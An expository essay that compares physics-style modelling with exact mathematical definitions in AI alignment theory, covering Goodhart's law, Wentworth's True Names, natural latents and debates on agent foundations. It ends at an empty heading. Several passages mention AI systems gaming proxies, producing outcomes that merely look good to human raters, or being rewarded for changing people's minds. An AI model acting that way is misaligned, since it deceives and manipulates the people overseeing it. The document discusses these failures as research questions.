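# Physics-Style Models and Exact Definitions in AI Alignment Theory

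## Two styles of theory and what alignment asks of them

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it, and change the training when they dislike the result. Fewer researchers work on theory, and they disagree about what a good theory would look like. Some want exact definitions of notions such as "goal" or "agent", and theorems that follow from them. Others work as physicists do, with simplified models, approximations whose error they can estimate, and measurements on real networks. Both groups start from the same facts about how neural networks learn.

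### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In a basic network, as Roberts (2021) describes in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, these are weights, which set how strongly one unit influences the units in the next layer, and biases, which set the threshold at which a unit fires. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes.

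The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. To reduce it during training, a computer repeatedly works out the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the parameters a small step that way. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter w, and the only example has input 1 and correct answer 2. Let the loss be (w − 2)². At w = 0 the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. More steps bring w close to 2. A large language model is trained the same way, with billions of parameters and trillions of fragments of text.

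*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers know the network's architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule exactly, and can record every parameter at every training step. It attributes the difficulty of understanding training to the very complicated ways these simple ingredients interact.

Generalisation means doing well on data that the network did not see in training, and a low training loss does not guarantee it. Roberts notes that deep networks can memorise random labels on images of pure noise, where there is nothing to generalise. He also uses the example of black-and-white images of nine pixels. There are 512 such images, and 2⁵¹², or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them into two classes. After a learner has seen the right class for 500 of the images, 4,096 sortings still agree with everything it has seen,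 one for each possible way to classify the last twelve. Since all of these fit the data equally well, which one the learner picks depends on its own tendencies, which researchers call its inductive bias.

Bayesian statistics offers an exact way to write such leanings down. It begins with a prior φ(w), which spreads probability over all parameter settings w before any data arrive. After n examples, each setting's weight is φ(w) multiplied by exp(−n·ℓ(w)), where ℓ(w) is the average loss per example (strictly, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer). Add up the weights in a region U of parameter space to get Z(U), divide by the total over the whole space, and the result is the posterior probability of that region:

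p(U) = Z(U) / Z(whole space), with Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw taken over U.

The posterior favours large regions of parameter space as well as regions that fit the data well. Suppose the loss is 0.10 throughout region A and 0.11 throughout region B, and the prior gives B a thousand times the weight of A. After 100 examples, the better fit favours A by a factor of about 2.7, so B is still about 370 times as probable. After 1,000 examples, the factor is about 22,000, and A is about 22 times as probable as B. Actual training does not draw parameters from this distribution, and Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, concede that the parameters it finds need not be the most probable ones. They use the posterior as a guide to which solutions training tends to reach, and experiments are needed to test whether it is a good one.

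### The demand on theory

Two networks can score equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently when the inputs change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues build their case on this possibility. They argue that present alignment techniques mostly control a model's behaviour indirectly, through its training data. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good conduct, or collect human judgements of its answers and train it to produce the ones people prefer. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point more strongly, stating that infinitely many functions match a training set and diverge elsewhere.

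Alignment therefore needs theory that supports reliable claims about behaviour nobody has observed. How reliable they must be depends on the use. A system that errs once in a million requests and answers a hundred million requests a day makes a hundred errors a day. UK AISI marks the ends of the scale with typing mistakes in a hospital's discharge notes, which hardly matter, and recommended overdoses, which matter a great deal. Attackers make errors more likely by deliberately searching for the rare inputs that cause them, so the institute holds that arguments about average behaviour give low assurance. Simon and colleagues, who write in the physicists' style, prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Much of the dispute about which style suits alignment comes from this difference.

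Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer people who doubt that theory is necessary because machine learning reached its present abilities with very little of it. Tinkerers built the early engines, but as pressures and temperatures rose, people died in accidents, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to keep the engines safe. Hoogland (2025) bases his case on the same history in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. This history supports the claim that extreme conditions make theory valuable. It gives less reason to hope that theory will come first, because thermodynamics developed while engines were already in use and sometimes exploding.

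### The mathematician's procedure

People from several research organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Timaeus, published a *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment*. Its list of programmes includes the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher. When a reader asked how mathematical approaches differ from other technical work, someone replied on the group's behalf that they involve building mathematical models of alignment, agency or learning and then looking for "non-trivial theorems (or at least conjectures) about these models".

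Kosoy tells Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent is, informally, a system that has goals, learns models of the world around it, and uses those models to make long-term plans. Her programme starts from this definition and aims to make it fully formal. A utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, can represent the goals, and a rule that maximises expected utility can represent the planning.

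The mathematician then tests the definition on cases. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a formal model of an ideal agent. It considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its world, gives simpler programs more weight, and acts to earn the most reward on average. Kosoy starts from this model and points out its defects. No algorithm can compute it, and it assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, which is false if the world contains someone who can simulate the agent. She responds by changing the mathematics so that an agent can work with an incomplete description of its world.

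As the last step, Kosoy would like to prove theorems about how much data an algorithm needs to learn a given fact, and eventually to define an aligned agent and prove that a particular algorithm meets the definition. Where a proof can't be found, she would accept well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do.

Theorems are attractive for alignment because they cover every case that satisfies their assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. The risk is that a definition can be exact without being what the alignment theorist John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimisation. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* (January 2025), a colleague of Lauren Greenspan, a physicist who writes on AI safety, warned that people in the field tend to reduce a rich idea to a precise formula, for instance by equating abstraction with description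 length, and then lose what the formula leaves out.

### The physicist's procedure

A physicist begins by choosing variables. Roberts observes that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are the wrong variables for understanding it, because they are enough to calculate its output but don't explain it. The physicist then simplifies. If any group among 100 particles may interact with its own strength, there are about 10³⁰ strengths to measure, and measuring them all amounts to writing down the outcome of every experiment in advance. If only pairs interact, 4,950 strengths remain. If the particles form a ring and each interacts only with its neighbours, 100 remain. If those strengths are all equal, one measurement determines the theory, which then predicts the results of all the other experiments. Roberts explains that physicists make such drastic assumptions because they agree with experimental results.

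The physicist also estimates the error from the simplification and compares the prediction with measurement, which is a different kind of rigour from proof. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen compares deductive proof in mathematics with stringent experimental testing in the natural sciences, and judges that deep learning has few theories that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions.

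In *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan (2025) sets out the standards by which physicists judge a theory. Causality means that the theory relates causes to effects, as when it derives a body's motion from the forces on it. Universality means that one quantitative theory describes systems of different kinds. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours, describes both magnetism and a phase transition in water. Consistency means that a theory does not contradict itself and agrees with other theories where their ranges overlap, as general relativity reduces to Newton's gravity in the appropriate limit.

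Consistency bears most directly on alignment. Greenspan writes that Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the planets' motion as well as Kepler's laws did, but only Kepler's account still fitted once physicists had Newton's theory of gravity. Two networks with the same training loss can likewise differ in how well they hold up beyond the available data. She adds that machine learning has no comparable way of sorting models that fit equally well. AI falls short on the other standards too. Researchers do not know which of the laws relating a model's size to its performance are universal, and they lack a causal account of abilities that appear at a particular scale.

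Physicists tolerate loose reasoning on the way to a result. Greenspan notes that they make order-of-magnitude estimates and have a feel for when the number three counts as large. She likes this approach for AI research but doubts that it transfers automatically. She thinks theorists overvalue simplicity, and that their tricks may work in physics only because a large body of established physics supports them. The organisers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a research competition held in July 2025, similarly warned entrants against mistaking an analogy for a law. Simon and colleagues are more confident, and propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on the mechanics of physics.

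### Temperature, measured and defined

People used thermometers long before anyone could say exactly what temperature was. Thermometers work because two bodies in contact eventually stop exchanging heat, and two bodies that are each in this balance with a third are also in balance with each other. If the third body is a thermometer, its readings can be used to compare objects that never touch. But mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure temperatures below that.

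Physicists use gases to get a better temperature scale. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the physicist ignores their individual positions and speeds and uses pressure P, volume V and the number of molecules N. Treating the molecules as points that exert no force on one another gives PV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Real molecules do exert forces, but mostly when they are close together, so in a thin gas the error grows in proportion to the density. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the error is about 0.02 per cent for nitrogen and 0.5 per cent for carbon dioxide. Experimenters can therefore measure at ever lower densities and extrapolate to zero density, where different gases give the same temperature.

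A mathematician defines temperature by 1/T = dS/dE, with the volume and the number of particles fixed. E is the body's energy, and S, its entropy, is k times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements the body can have at that energy. The definition must first reproduce what thermometers do. When two bodies share a fixed amount of energy, they settle at the division with the most arrangements, where S₁ + S₂ is as large as possible. At that point, moving a little energy from one body to the other doesn't change the total entropy to first order, so dS₁/dE₁ = dS₂/dE₂, and the two temperatures are equal.

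The exact definition also covers cases that no gas thermometer can measure. Suppose each of 1,000 tiny magnets is in either a low-energy or a high-energy state. With 250 in the high state, raising one more roughly triples the number of arrangements, so entropy grows with energy and the temperature is positive. With 750 in the high state, raising one more cuts the number to about a third, so entropy falls as energy rises and the temperature is negative. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in the atomic nuclei of a crystal in 1951. Such a system gives up energy to any body at a positive temperature, so it is hotter than all of them. But the definition applies only to a system that has settled into balance.

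### Who works in which style

People move between these two ways of working. Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason, two mathematical physicists, derived entropy from axioms about which states of a system can turn into which others. Gauss counted primes and guessed the law for how they thin out, a century before anyone proved it. Roberts wrote his book on deep learning theory with Sho Yaida, a physicist, and Boris Hanin, a mathematician. In alignment, people from Timaeus are behind the mathematical call, and Timaeus also helped to organise the physics competition. Kosoy, who wants theorems, told Petillo that she also hopes to set up an experimental group to work alongside her.

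Two bodies of work have applied the physicists' style to learning most intensively. Both use the fact that the factor exp(−n·ℓ(w)) in the posterior has the same form as the factor exp(−E/kT), which physicists use to weight the states of a system at temperature T. The loss ℓ(w) takes the place of the energy E, and the number of examples n takes the place of 1/kT.

Statistical mechanics is the physics of systems with very many parts. Applied to learning, it should determine whether a few averaged quantities can predict how a typical network's error falls as the data grow, and how large the network must be for the prediction to be accurate. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, compares regions of parameter space that contain different solutions. It should determine which solution has the most posterior probability and at what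 amount of data that changes. Hoogland hopes it will also connect the training data to a network's internal structures closely enough to predict how the network generalises.

The two styles overlap, and their boundary is disputed. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critic objects that people find interesting thermodynamic quantities in networks and then wrongly credit them to singular learning theory's particular approximation. The critic would rather describe such findings in common physics terms, such as free energy and susceptibility, and leave open which theory explains them.

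## Exact definitions that hold under optimisation

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains why some people think alignment depends on agent foundations, research that seeks a mathematical account of agents, their goals and their reasoning, mostly without experiments. Wentworth starts with proxies, the measurable stand-ins that people use for what they want. He argues that a proxy that works in everyday use fails when something optimises hard for it, as a powerful AI system would. He also argues that some concepts have True Names, exact definitions that hold up under such optimisation, and that alignment needs them for its central concepts.

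### Goodhart's law

Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet nail factory that planners rewarded for the number of nails it made. Within a few years it was making tiny, useless nails. The planners switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made heavy lumps of steel. Goodhart's law is the general rule that a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes the target of optimisation.

Searching is one way to optimise, and a search applies more pressure the more options it covers. Suppose a scoring rule rates plans correctly except for one plan in a million, which is harmful but gets the top score. A person who compares ten plans has about a one in 100,000 chance of seeing such a plan. A system that compares ten million will see about ten of them and almost certainly choose one, even though the rule is just as accurate as before.

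Wentworth applies the law to a simple scheme in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to bring about those labelled good. People sometimes approve of bad outcomes, so the system learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even with perfect labels, the system might learn a goal that agrees with the labels only under training conditions. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use condoms. Both faults do little harm until the system optimises hard.

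This doesn't show that alignment without True Names is impossible, and Wentworth doesn't claim that it does. Competition and reputation gave buyers good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. He worries that people who rely on luck can't tell whether they got lucky, because the failures look fine at first glance. Some readers objected that good human oversight of training may be enough under moderate optimisation pressure, and that only extreme pressure makes True Names necessary. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how hard one expects future systems to optimise.

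### Correlation and mutual information

To show that some formulations survive optimisation pressure, Wentworth imagines engineers designing secure electronic equipment that leaks a radio signal. They ensure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but an adversary still learns something about the internal signals from fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four factors.

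For example, let the inside signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². Correlation measures how well a straight line relates two quantities, and it is zero when the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Here XY = X³, which averages 0, and X also averages 0, so the correlation is zero. But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is −1 or 1. This raises the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly from one third to two thirds. A fourth-order statistic detects the dependence, since X²Y² averages 2/3 but would average 4/9 if X and Y were independent.

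Mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence. Its definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the unit is the bit. The pair (0, 0) has probability 1/3, against 1/9 if the signals were independent, so it contributes (1/3)·log₂3, or about 0.528. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/3, against 2/9, and contribute about 0.195 each. The total is 0.918 bits. X carries log₂3, or 1.585 bits, so the leak gives away more than half of it.

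The mutual information between X and Y is zero only if p(x,y) = p(x)·p(y) for every pair, so seeing Y never changes the probabilities of X. Anything an adversary calculates from Y alone is then also independent of X. This guarantee covers every attack on that signal, including attacks nobody has invented and those with unlimited computing power. Zero correlation is an equally exact condition but doesn't provide this guarantee, so exactness alone doesn't make a formulation a True Name.

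The guarantee covers only the signal the engineers modelled. Suppose the device holds a secret bit K, its radio leaks a random bit R, and its electricity use reveals whether K and R are equal. Each signal alone has zero mutual information with K, but someone who observes both knows K exactly. The engineers should have calculated the mutual information between K and everything the adversary can observe, taken together, but they can only do that for channels they have thought of. A proof about radio gives no protection against a leak through the casing if it also vibrates in time with the calculation.

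Critics also objected that no finite set of measurements can establish that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about proxies that generalise badly, and that a small error does little harm if it stays small everywhere. If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, the option with the best proxy has a true value at most 2ε below the best available. Similarly, a leak of 0.0001 bits of mutual information can improve an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Engineers can try to derive such a bound from the physics of the device, for instance from the thickness of its shielding, rather than rely on samples alone, though the bound still depends on their having the physics right.

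### How to recognise a good definition

Wentworth's essay suggests looking for True Names by studying different instances of a concept and checking whether the same formulation emerges from each, since a formulation that generalises well should turn up in many places. Computability is the usual precedent, because several independent definitions of it turned out to be equivalent. To test a candidate, a researcher shows, by proof and by experiment, that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information does well on this test. For example, Claude Shannon proved that its maximum value for a noisy channel is the highest rate at which messages can be sent reliably through the channel.

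In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes Newton having to work out force, mass and acceleration all at once. The relation F = ma showed that Newton had found the right concepts. Wentworth says elsewhere that the main reason to expect "force" to generalise is how strongly this relation holds in experiments, whereas for information and probability the main reason is proof.

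An experimental relation can fail outside the range where it has been tested. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, is about 0.5 per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and at nine tenths it gives less than half the true value. Force remained a useful concept after Einstein, but physicists had to change the equations that use it. If the concepts that alignment needs are like force, a definition that fits every system tested so far could still need revision for much more capable ones.

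Wentworth uses the example of a financial market to reject the definition of an agent as an expected utility maximiser. Some theorems seem to show that any system nobody can exploit through a series of trades must act as if it maximised expected utility. An ideal financial market can't be exploited this way, yet it has no utility function. Suppose its traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on which traders grew rich along the way, so the market's holdings alone don't determine its preferences. The theorems assume that preferences don't depend on how a system reached its current holdings. Wentworth concludes that the mathematics of ideal agents needs to change. Whether a theory of agents needs to be checked against real cases like this is disputed.

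### Do such definitions exist?

Someone can accept all of this about information and still doubt that "goal" or "human values" has a True Name. One critic gave the example of asking what a crab is, which may be a badly posed question. Several lineages of crustaceans have separately evolved crab-like bodies, and biologists can describe them in detail, but there may be no exact condition that picks out the crabs. A defender of True Names answered that the real concept may lie nearby, perhaps in how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals. This answer keeps the hope of an exact theory but gives up the original concept. If researchers did the same with "human values", they might end up with an exact definition of something other than human values.

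In the AXRP interview, Wentworth divides concepts in a similar way. Physicists could define force and pressure without a general theory of concepts, but he doubts that anyone could do the same for "water bottle" or "sunglasses". He groups agency with force and pressure, though he admits that nobody is finding its definition quickly. He is optimistic because he thinks every concept looks messy until someone finds the right formulation. As an undergraduate he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later changed his mind. That is some evidence, but the history of science records successful definitions much better than failed searches, so it probably makes success look more common than it is.

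The same critic gave the example of protein folding. The Standard Model of particle physics covers all the physics that matters for how a protein folds, yet biologists still needed AlphaFold, a DeepMind neural network that learned from known structures, to predict protein shapes well. Applying an exact theory to a particular case can be most of the work. Even with a perfect definition of "goal", a researcher would still have to work out where to find the goals in a network with billions of parameters.

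A definition can also be exact and describe the wrong thing. MIRI's work on tiling agents concerns an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. A consistent proof system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies on one has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same one. The problem is precise and, for agents of that kind, real. The critic objects that people want successors to behave well and don't care whether AI systems can prove things about them. Wentworth's test would reveal this mismatch only if someone compared the definition with the agents people actually build, as he compared utility functions with markets.

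Human values are even harder to define exactly, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Wentworth suggests looking for the True Name of a "pointer" to values. A competitive market, for instance, leads manufacturers to make nails that people find valuable without anyone defining a valuable nail. Critics replied that choosing a pointer is itself a question of values. For example, a rule that gave people whatever they would approve of in hindsight would reward an AI system for changing their minds.

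### Natural abstractions

In his own research, Wentworth tries to define abstraction, one of the concepts that the others depend on. A utility function needs inputs, and people care about apples and music far more than about the exact state of every particle in the universe, so a theory of goals needs an account of these higher-level things. An abstraction, as he uses the term, is a summary that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, a water bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation.

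His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same abstractions, because the structure of the world favours them. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates this from his further claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which an observer can recover from many parts of a system. An observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but can learn almost nothing about the atoms in a distant patch from the velocity of a single atom.

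One piece of evidence is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. As with the nine-pixel images, a few examples are compatible with an enormous number of sortings, so children must have a strong inductive bias towards the groupings that people name. But children all have human brains, and the hypothesis also covers AI systems, for which the evidence is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that image networks often learn similar features, but that networks trained on one mathematical task learned different representations in different orders, even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order.

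### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition and prove a theorem about it. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

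- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose A, B and C are independent coin flips, X₁ is the pair (A, B) and X₂ is the pair (A, C). Then A is a natural latent. The pair (A, B) satisfies mediation, but it isn't redundant because X₂ contains no information about B. A constant is redundant, since either variable determines it, but it doesn't satisfy mediation because X₁ and X₂ still share A.

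The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may think in completely different terms. It assumes that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into these two parts, and each have a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix a value of Bob's. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet each determines Alice's latent. Two independent variables can determine the same quantity only if it is constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂ for the same reason.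 Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so the mediation error is zero. They nearly always have the same majority, and the redundancy error, which is the uncertainty about the first batch's majority given the second batch, is only 0.058 bits. The theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority given the bias to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

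The main physical example is temperature. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Both properties depend on the gas being in equilibrium, as does the exact definition of temperature.

Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a coin flip and X₂ matches it 90 per cent of the time. Any quantity that can be determined with certainty from either flip alone must be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the flips usually match. Using X₁ as an approximate latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent given X₂, a large error for a one-bit quantity.

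### The gap between the claims and the theorems

The theorem shows when one agent can translate a concept into another's terms, but not that agents will have such concepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect they often will, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what two parts of the world share, and a system with limited capacity has reason to use a small summary. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

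In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner had found the same gap between the hypothesis and Wentworth's results at the time. No theorem showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that natural abstractions are distinct rather than blending continuously into one another, or that they are small. Wentworth had described the claim that far-away information has a small summary as "basically proven", but later agreed that this was too strong. He also told the three critics that a proof he had hoped to use, about the form of the probability distributions involved, was wrong, and that he now thought the statement it was meant to prove was 80 per cent likely to be false.

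An early result of his, the Telephone Theorem, illustrates another of their complaints. It implies that a chain of variables passing along a signal will, in the long run, either preserve a piece of information perfectly or lose it completely. This describes an infinite limit, but most useful abstractions operate at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. The error terms in the 2025 theorem largely answer this complaint, since they apply to finite systems.

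The 2025 theorem does less to address their point that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of the midpoint. An observer can learn the side from either position, so the information is redundant. But physicists also describe particles by their centre of mass and separation, and in that description only the centre of mass reveals the side. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division, so its guarantee would not cover an AI system that divided the world differently from humans.

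Information theory also doesn't account for how hard it is to decode something. A one-way function is easy to compute, and its output contains all the information in its input, but recovering the input from the output is practically impossible. Alice's latent could likewise be a function of Bob's, and she might still be unable to find it in his head. This is probably the most serious of the objections for people who hope to read human concepts inside a neural network.

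Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that no major empirical test of the hypothesis had taken place almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test it. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) later argued directly against the hypothesis, and its case largely overlaps with an earlier argument that abstractions depend on the observer.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that he and Lorell are now looking for the next one. Natural latents can suggest which variables belong in a high-level law, but they give little guidance on the law itself. How to represent abstractions and how to generate realistic fine detail from a high-level description also remain open problems. Wentworth also wants to study trained networks to learn how patterns in the world end up inside them, and expects to need singular learning theory or something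 like it. He considers this work much less developed.

The field is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work on the topic full time. It also lists related theories by others, including Sam Eisenstat's account of concepts, called condensation. Other writers were still citing Wentworth's essay on True Names in June 2026, for example in the post *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*.

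According to the update, the purpose of this work is to understand an AI system's internal concepts well enough to find a good target among them, then redirect the system's search towards that target. Some critics replied that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like human ones. Others doubted that an AI system will keep its goals in one place where a researcher could replace them. The theorem on natural latents doesn't settle either question.

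## Whether a theory of agents needs experiments

Wentworth tests his definitions against markets and hopes to learn from trained networks, but some researchers in agent foundations run no experiments. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (August 2025) defends this approach. Altair, of the research group Dovetail, reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems, and he writes that he has never felt he needed an experiment next. He concedes that this work is odd, because it uses almost purely mathematical methods to study a real phenomenon. Mathematicians needn't care whether their axioms describe anything real, and scientists usually start from something they can observe.

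### Altair's argument

His case rests on four claims:

- Powerful agents don't exist yet. Nobody can experiment on them, and he thinks they would be deadly by default, so building one to study it would not be worth the risk. Present AI models, in his view, don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand.
- Agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so a theory of agents can leave out the details of brains and chips.
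- The necessary information is already in hand. Researchers know the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and they have spent their lives among agents. They still have to work out what follows, much as a mathematician works out what follows from axioms.
- Computability theory, the study of what step-by-step methods can calculate, grew in the same way. Altair doubts that Alan Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper, and thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed the theory a century earlier if they had considered it urgent.

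Altair contrasts agents with matter. Everyday experience fits many theories of matter, so chemists needed experiments to choose between them. He also accepts that people who study how existing AI models work should experiment on those models.

In the comments, his position was narrower than many readers had assumed. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether experiments help before there is a theory to test.

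### Humans and present AI systems

An anonymous commenter replied that scientists often study things nobody has yet produced. No one has found a material that superconducts at room temperature, but researchers looking for one can still experiment on the materials they have. Researchers who study agency can likewise experiment on humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes pursue goals, and on AI models, which are easy to question. If a theory predicts nothing about either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about a more powerful system. The commenter also cited Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first minds people build to be messy, with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves, so a theory that covers only agents that have such a goal would not apply to them.

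Altair says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is in tension with his claim that present models don't display the phenomenon. The two statements are consistent if people can use present systems to test a finished theory but not to find one. However, thermometers came before the exact definition of temperature, which gives some reason to doubt that testing and discovery are so separate.

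Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which is very hard to test by experiment, and asked for a prediction about real systems. Cole Wyeth offered one based on the ideal predictor inside AIXI, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from this predictor's distribution without further training, and he reported that they apparently do. He called the evidence very loose. The example shows that a theory of ideal reasoners can suggest an experiment on current models, though a model trained on a huge amount of varied text might do well at this for other reasons.

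Even if agency doesn't depend on its material, as Altair claims, someone still has to check by observation that a particular system meets a theorem's assumptions. The same equation describes a pendulum making small swings and an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, so a theorem about the equation covers both. But a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees takes about 18 per cent longer per swing than the equation predicts. The anonymous commenter made a similar point about people, who behave like agents in some respects and not in others. We have to observe people to learn which respects those are.

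### Is the information already in hand?

Researchers know the rules of a network's training exactly but struggle to understand the trained network, which supports Altair's claim that understanding is scarcer than data. Experiments can still be useful, because they can help people discover facts that already follow from the definitions.

Gauss's guess about the primes is a good example, since the definition of a prime already fixes how many there are below a million. His refined formula, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, and there are actually 78,498. The formula has been too high in every large count so far, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the error changes sign infinitely often. Counting suggested the formula, and a proof was needed to show that it would not always be too high.

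Mateusz Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computability persuasive, but still thought that agents might be more like complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but must observe or simulate others. His example was Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use is proportional to its body mass raised to the power of about 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses about 1,000 times as much energy. If energy use grew in proportion to surface area, the figure would be about 460. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law mathematically from the properties of the networks that carry resources around the body, but they already knew from measurements which exponent they had to explain.

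### Successes and forgotten failures

The anonymous commenter complained mainly about selection effects, the same bias towards remembered successes that weakens Wentworth's case for optimism about exact definitions. Most pure mathematics is never put to practical use, but popular accounts focus on the mathematics that was. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 elegant theories describe the world, and historians write about all 10 successes and 10 of the failures. Their readers would estimate a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 1%.

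The commenter applied this to computability as well. Conor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, had argued that people found a deep and correct way to think about computation, but that there may be no equivalent for subjects such as how to do philosophy. Likening agency to computation assumes that agency also has a neat formulation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, once made a similar objection: planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and sociologists can't study happiness the same way. He replied to Altair's post that he had changed his mind and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

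A commenter called aysja answered with a list of ideas that people first reached by thought. It included Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's principle of relativity, Claude Shannon's information theory, Turing machines, Rolf Landauer's lower limit on the heat produced by erasing a bit of information, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose structure doesn't simply repeat. aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a low success rate doesn't count against an approach if its successes are valuable enough. A project with a one per cent chance of success is still worth doing if success would be worth more than a hundred times the effort it takes.

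The anonymous commenter replied that scientists had refined those ideas, and thrown out mistaken ones, by testing them. Many of the cases support this. Schrödinger reasoned from measurements of how X-rays cause mutations, and experimenters measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, half a century after Landauer proposed his limit. In these cases the concept came from thought, and experiments came before it, after it, or both. The list therefore supports Altair's way of working at his present stage better than it supports never testing a theory, which would leave no way to tell which ten of 1,000 theories to keep.

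### What Turing analysed

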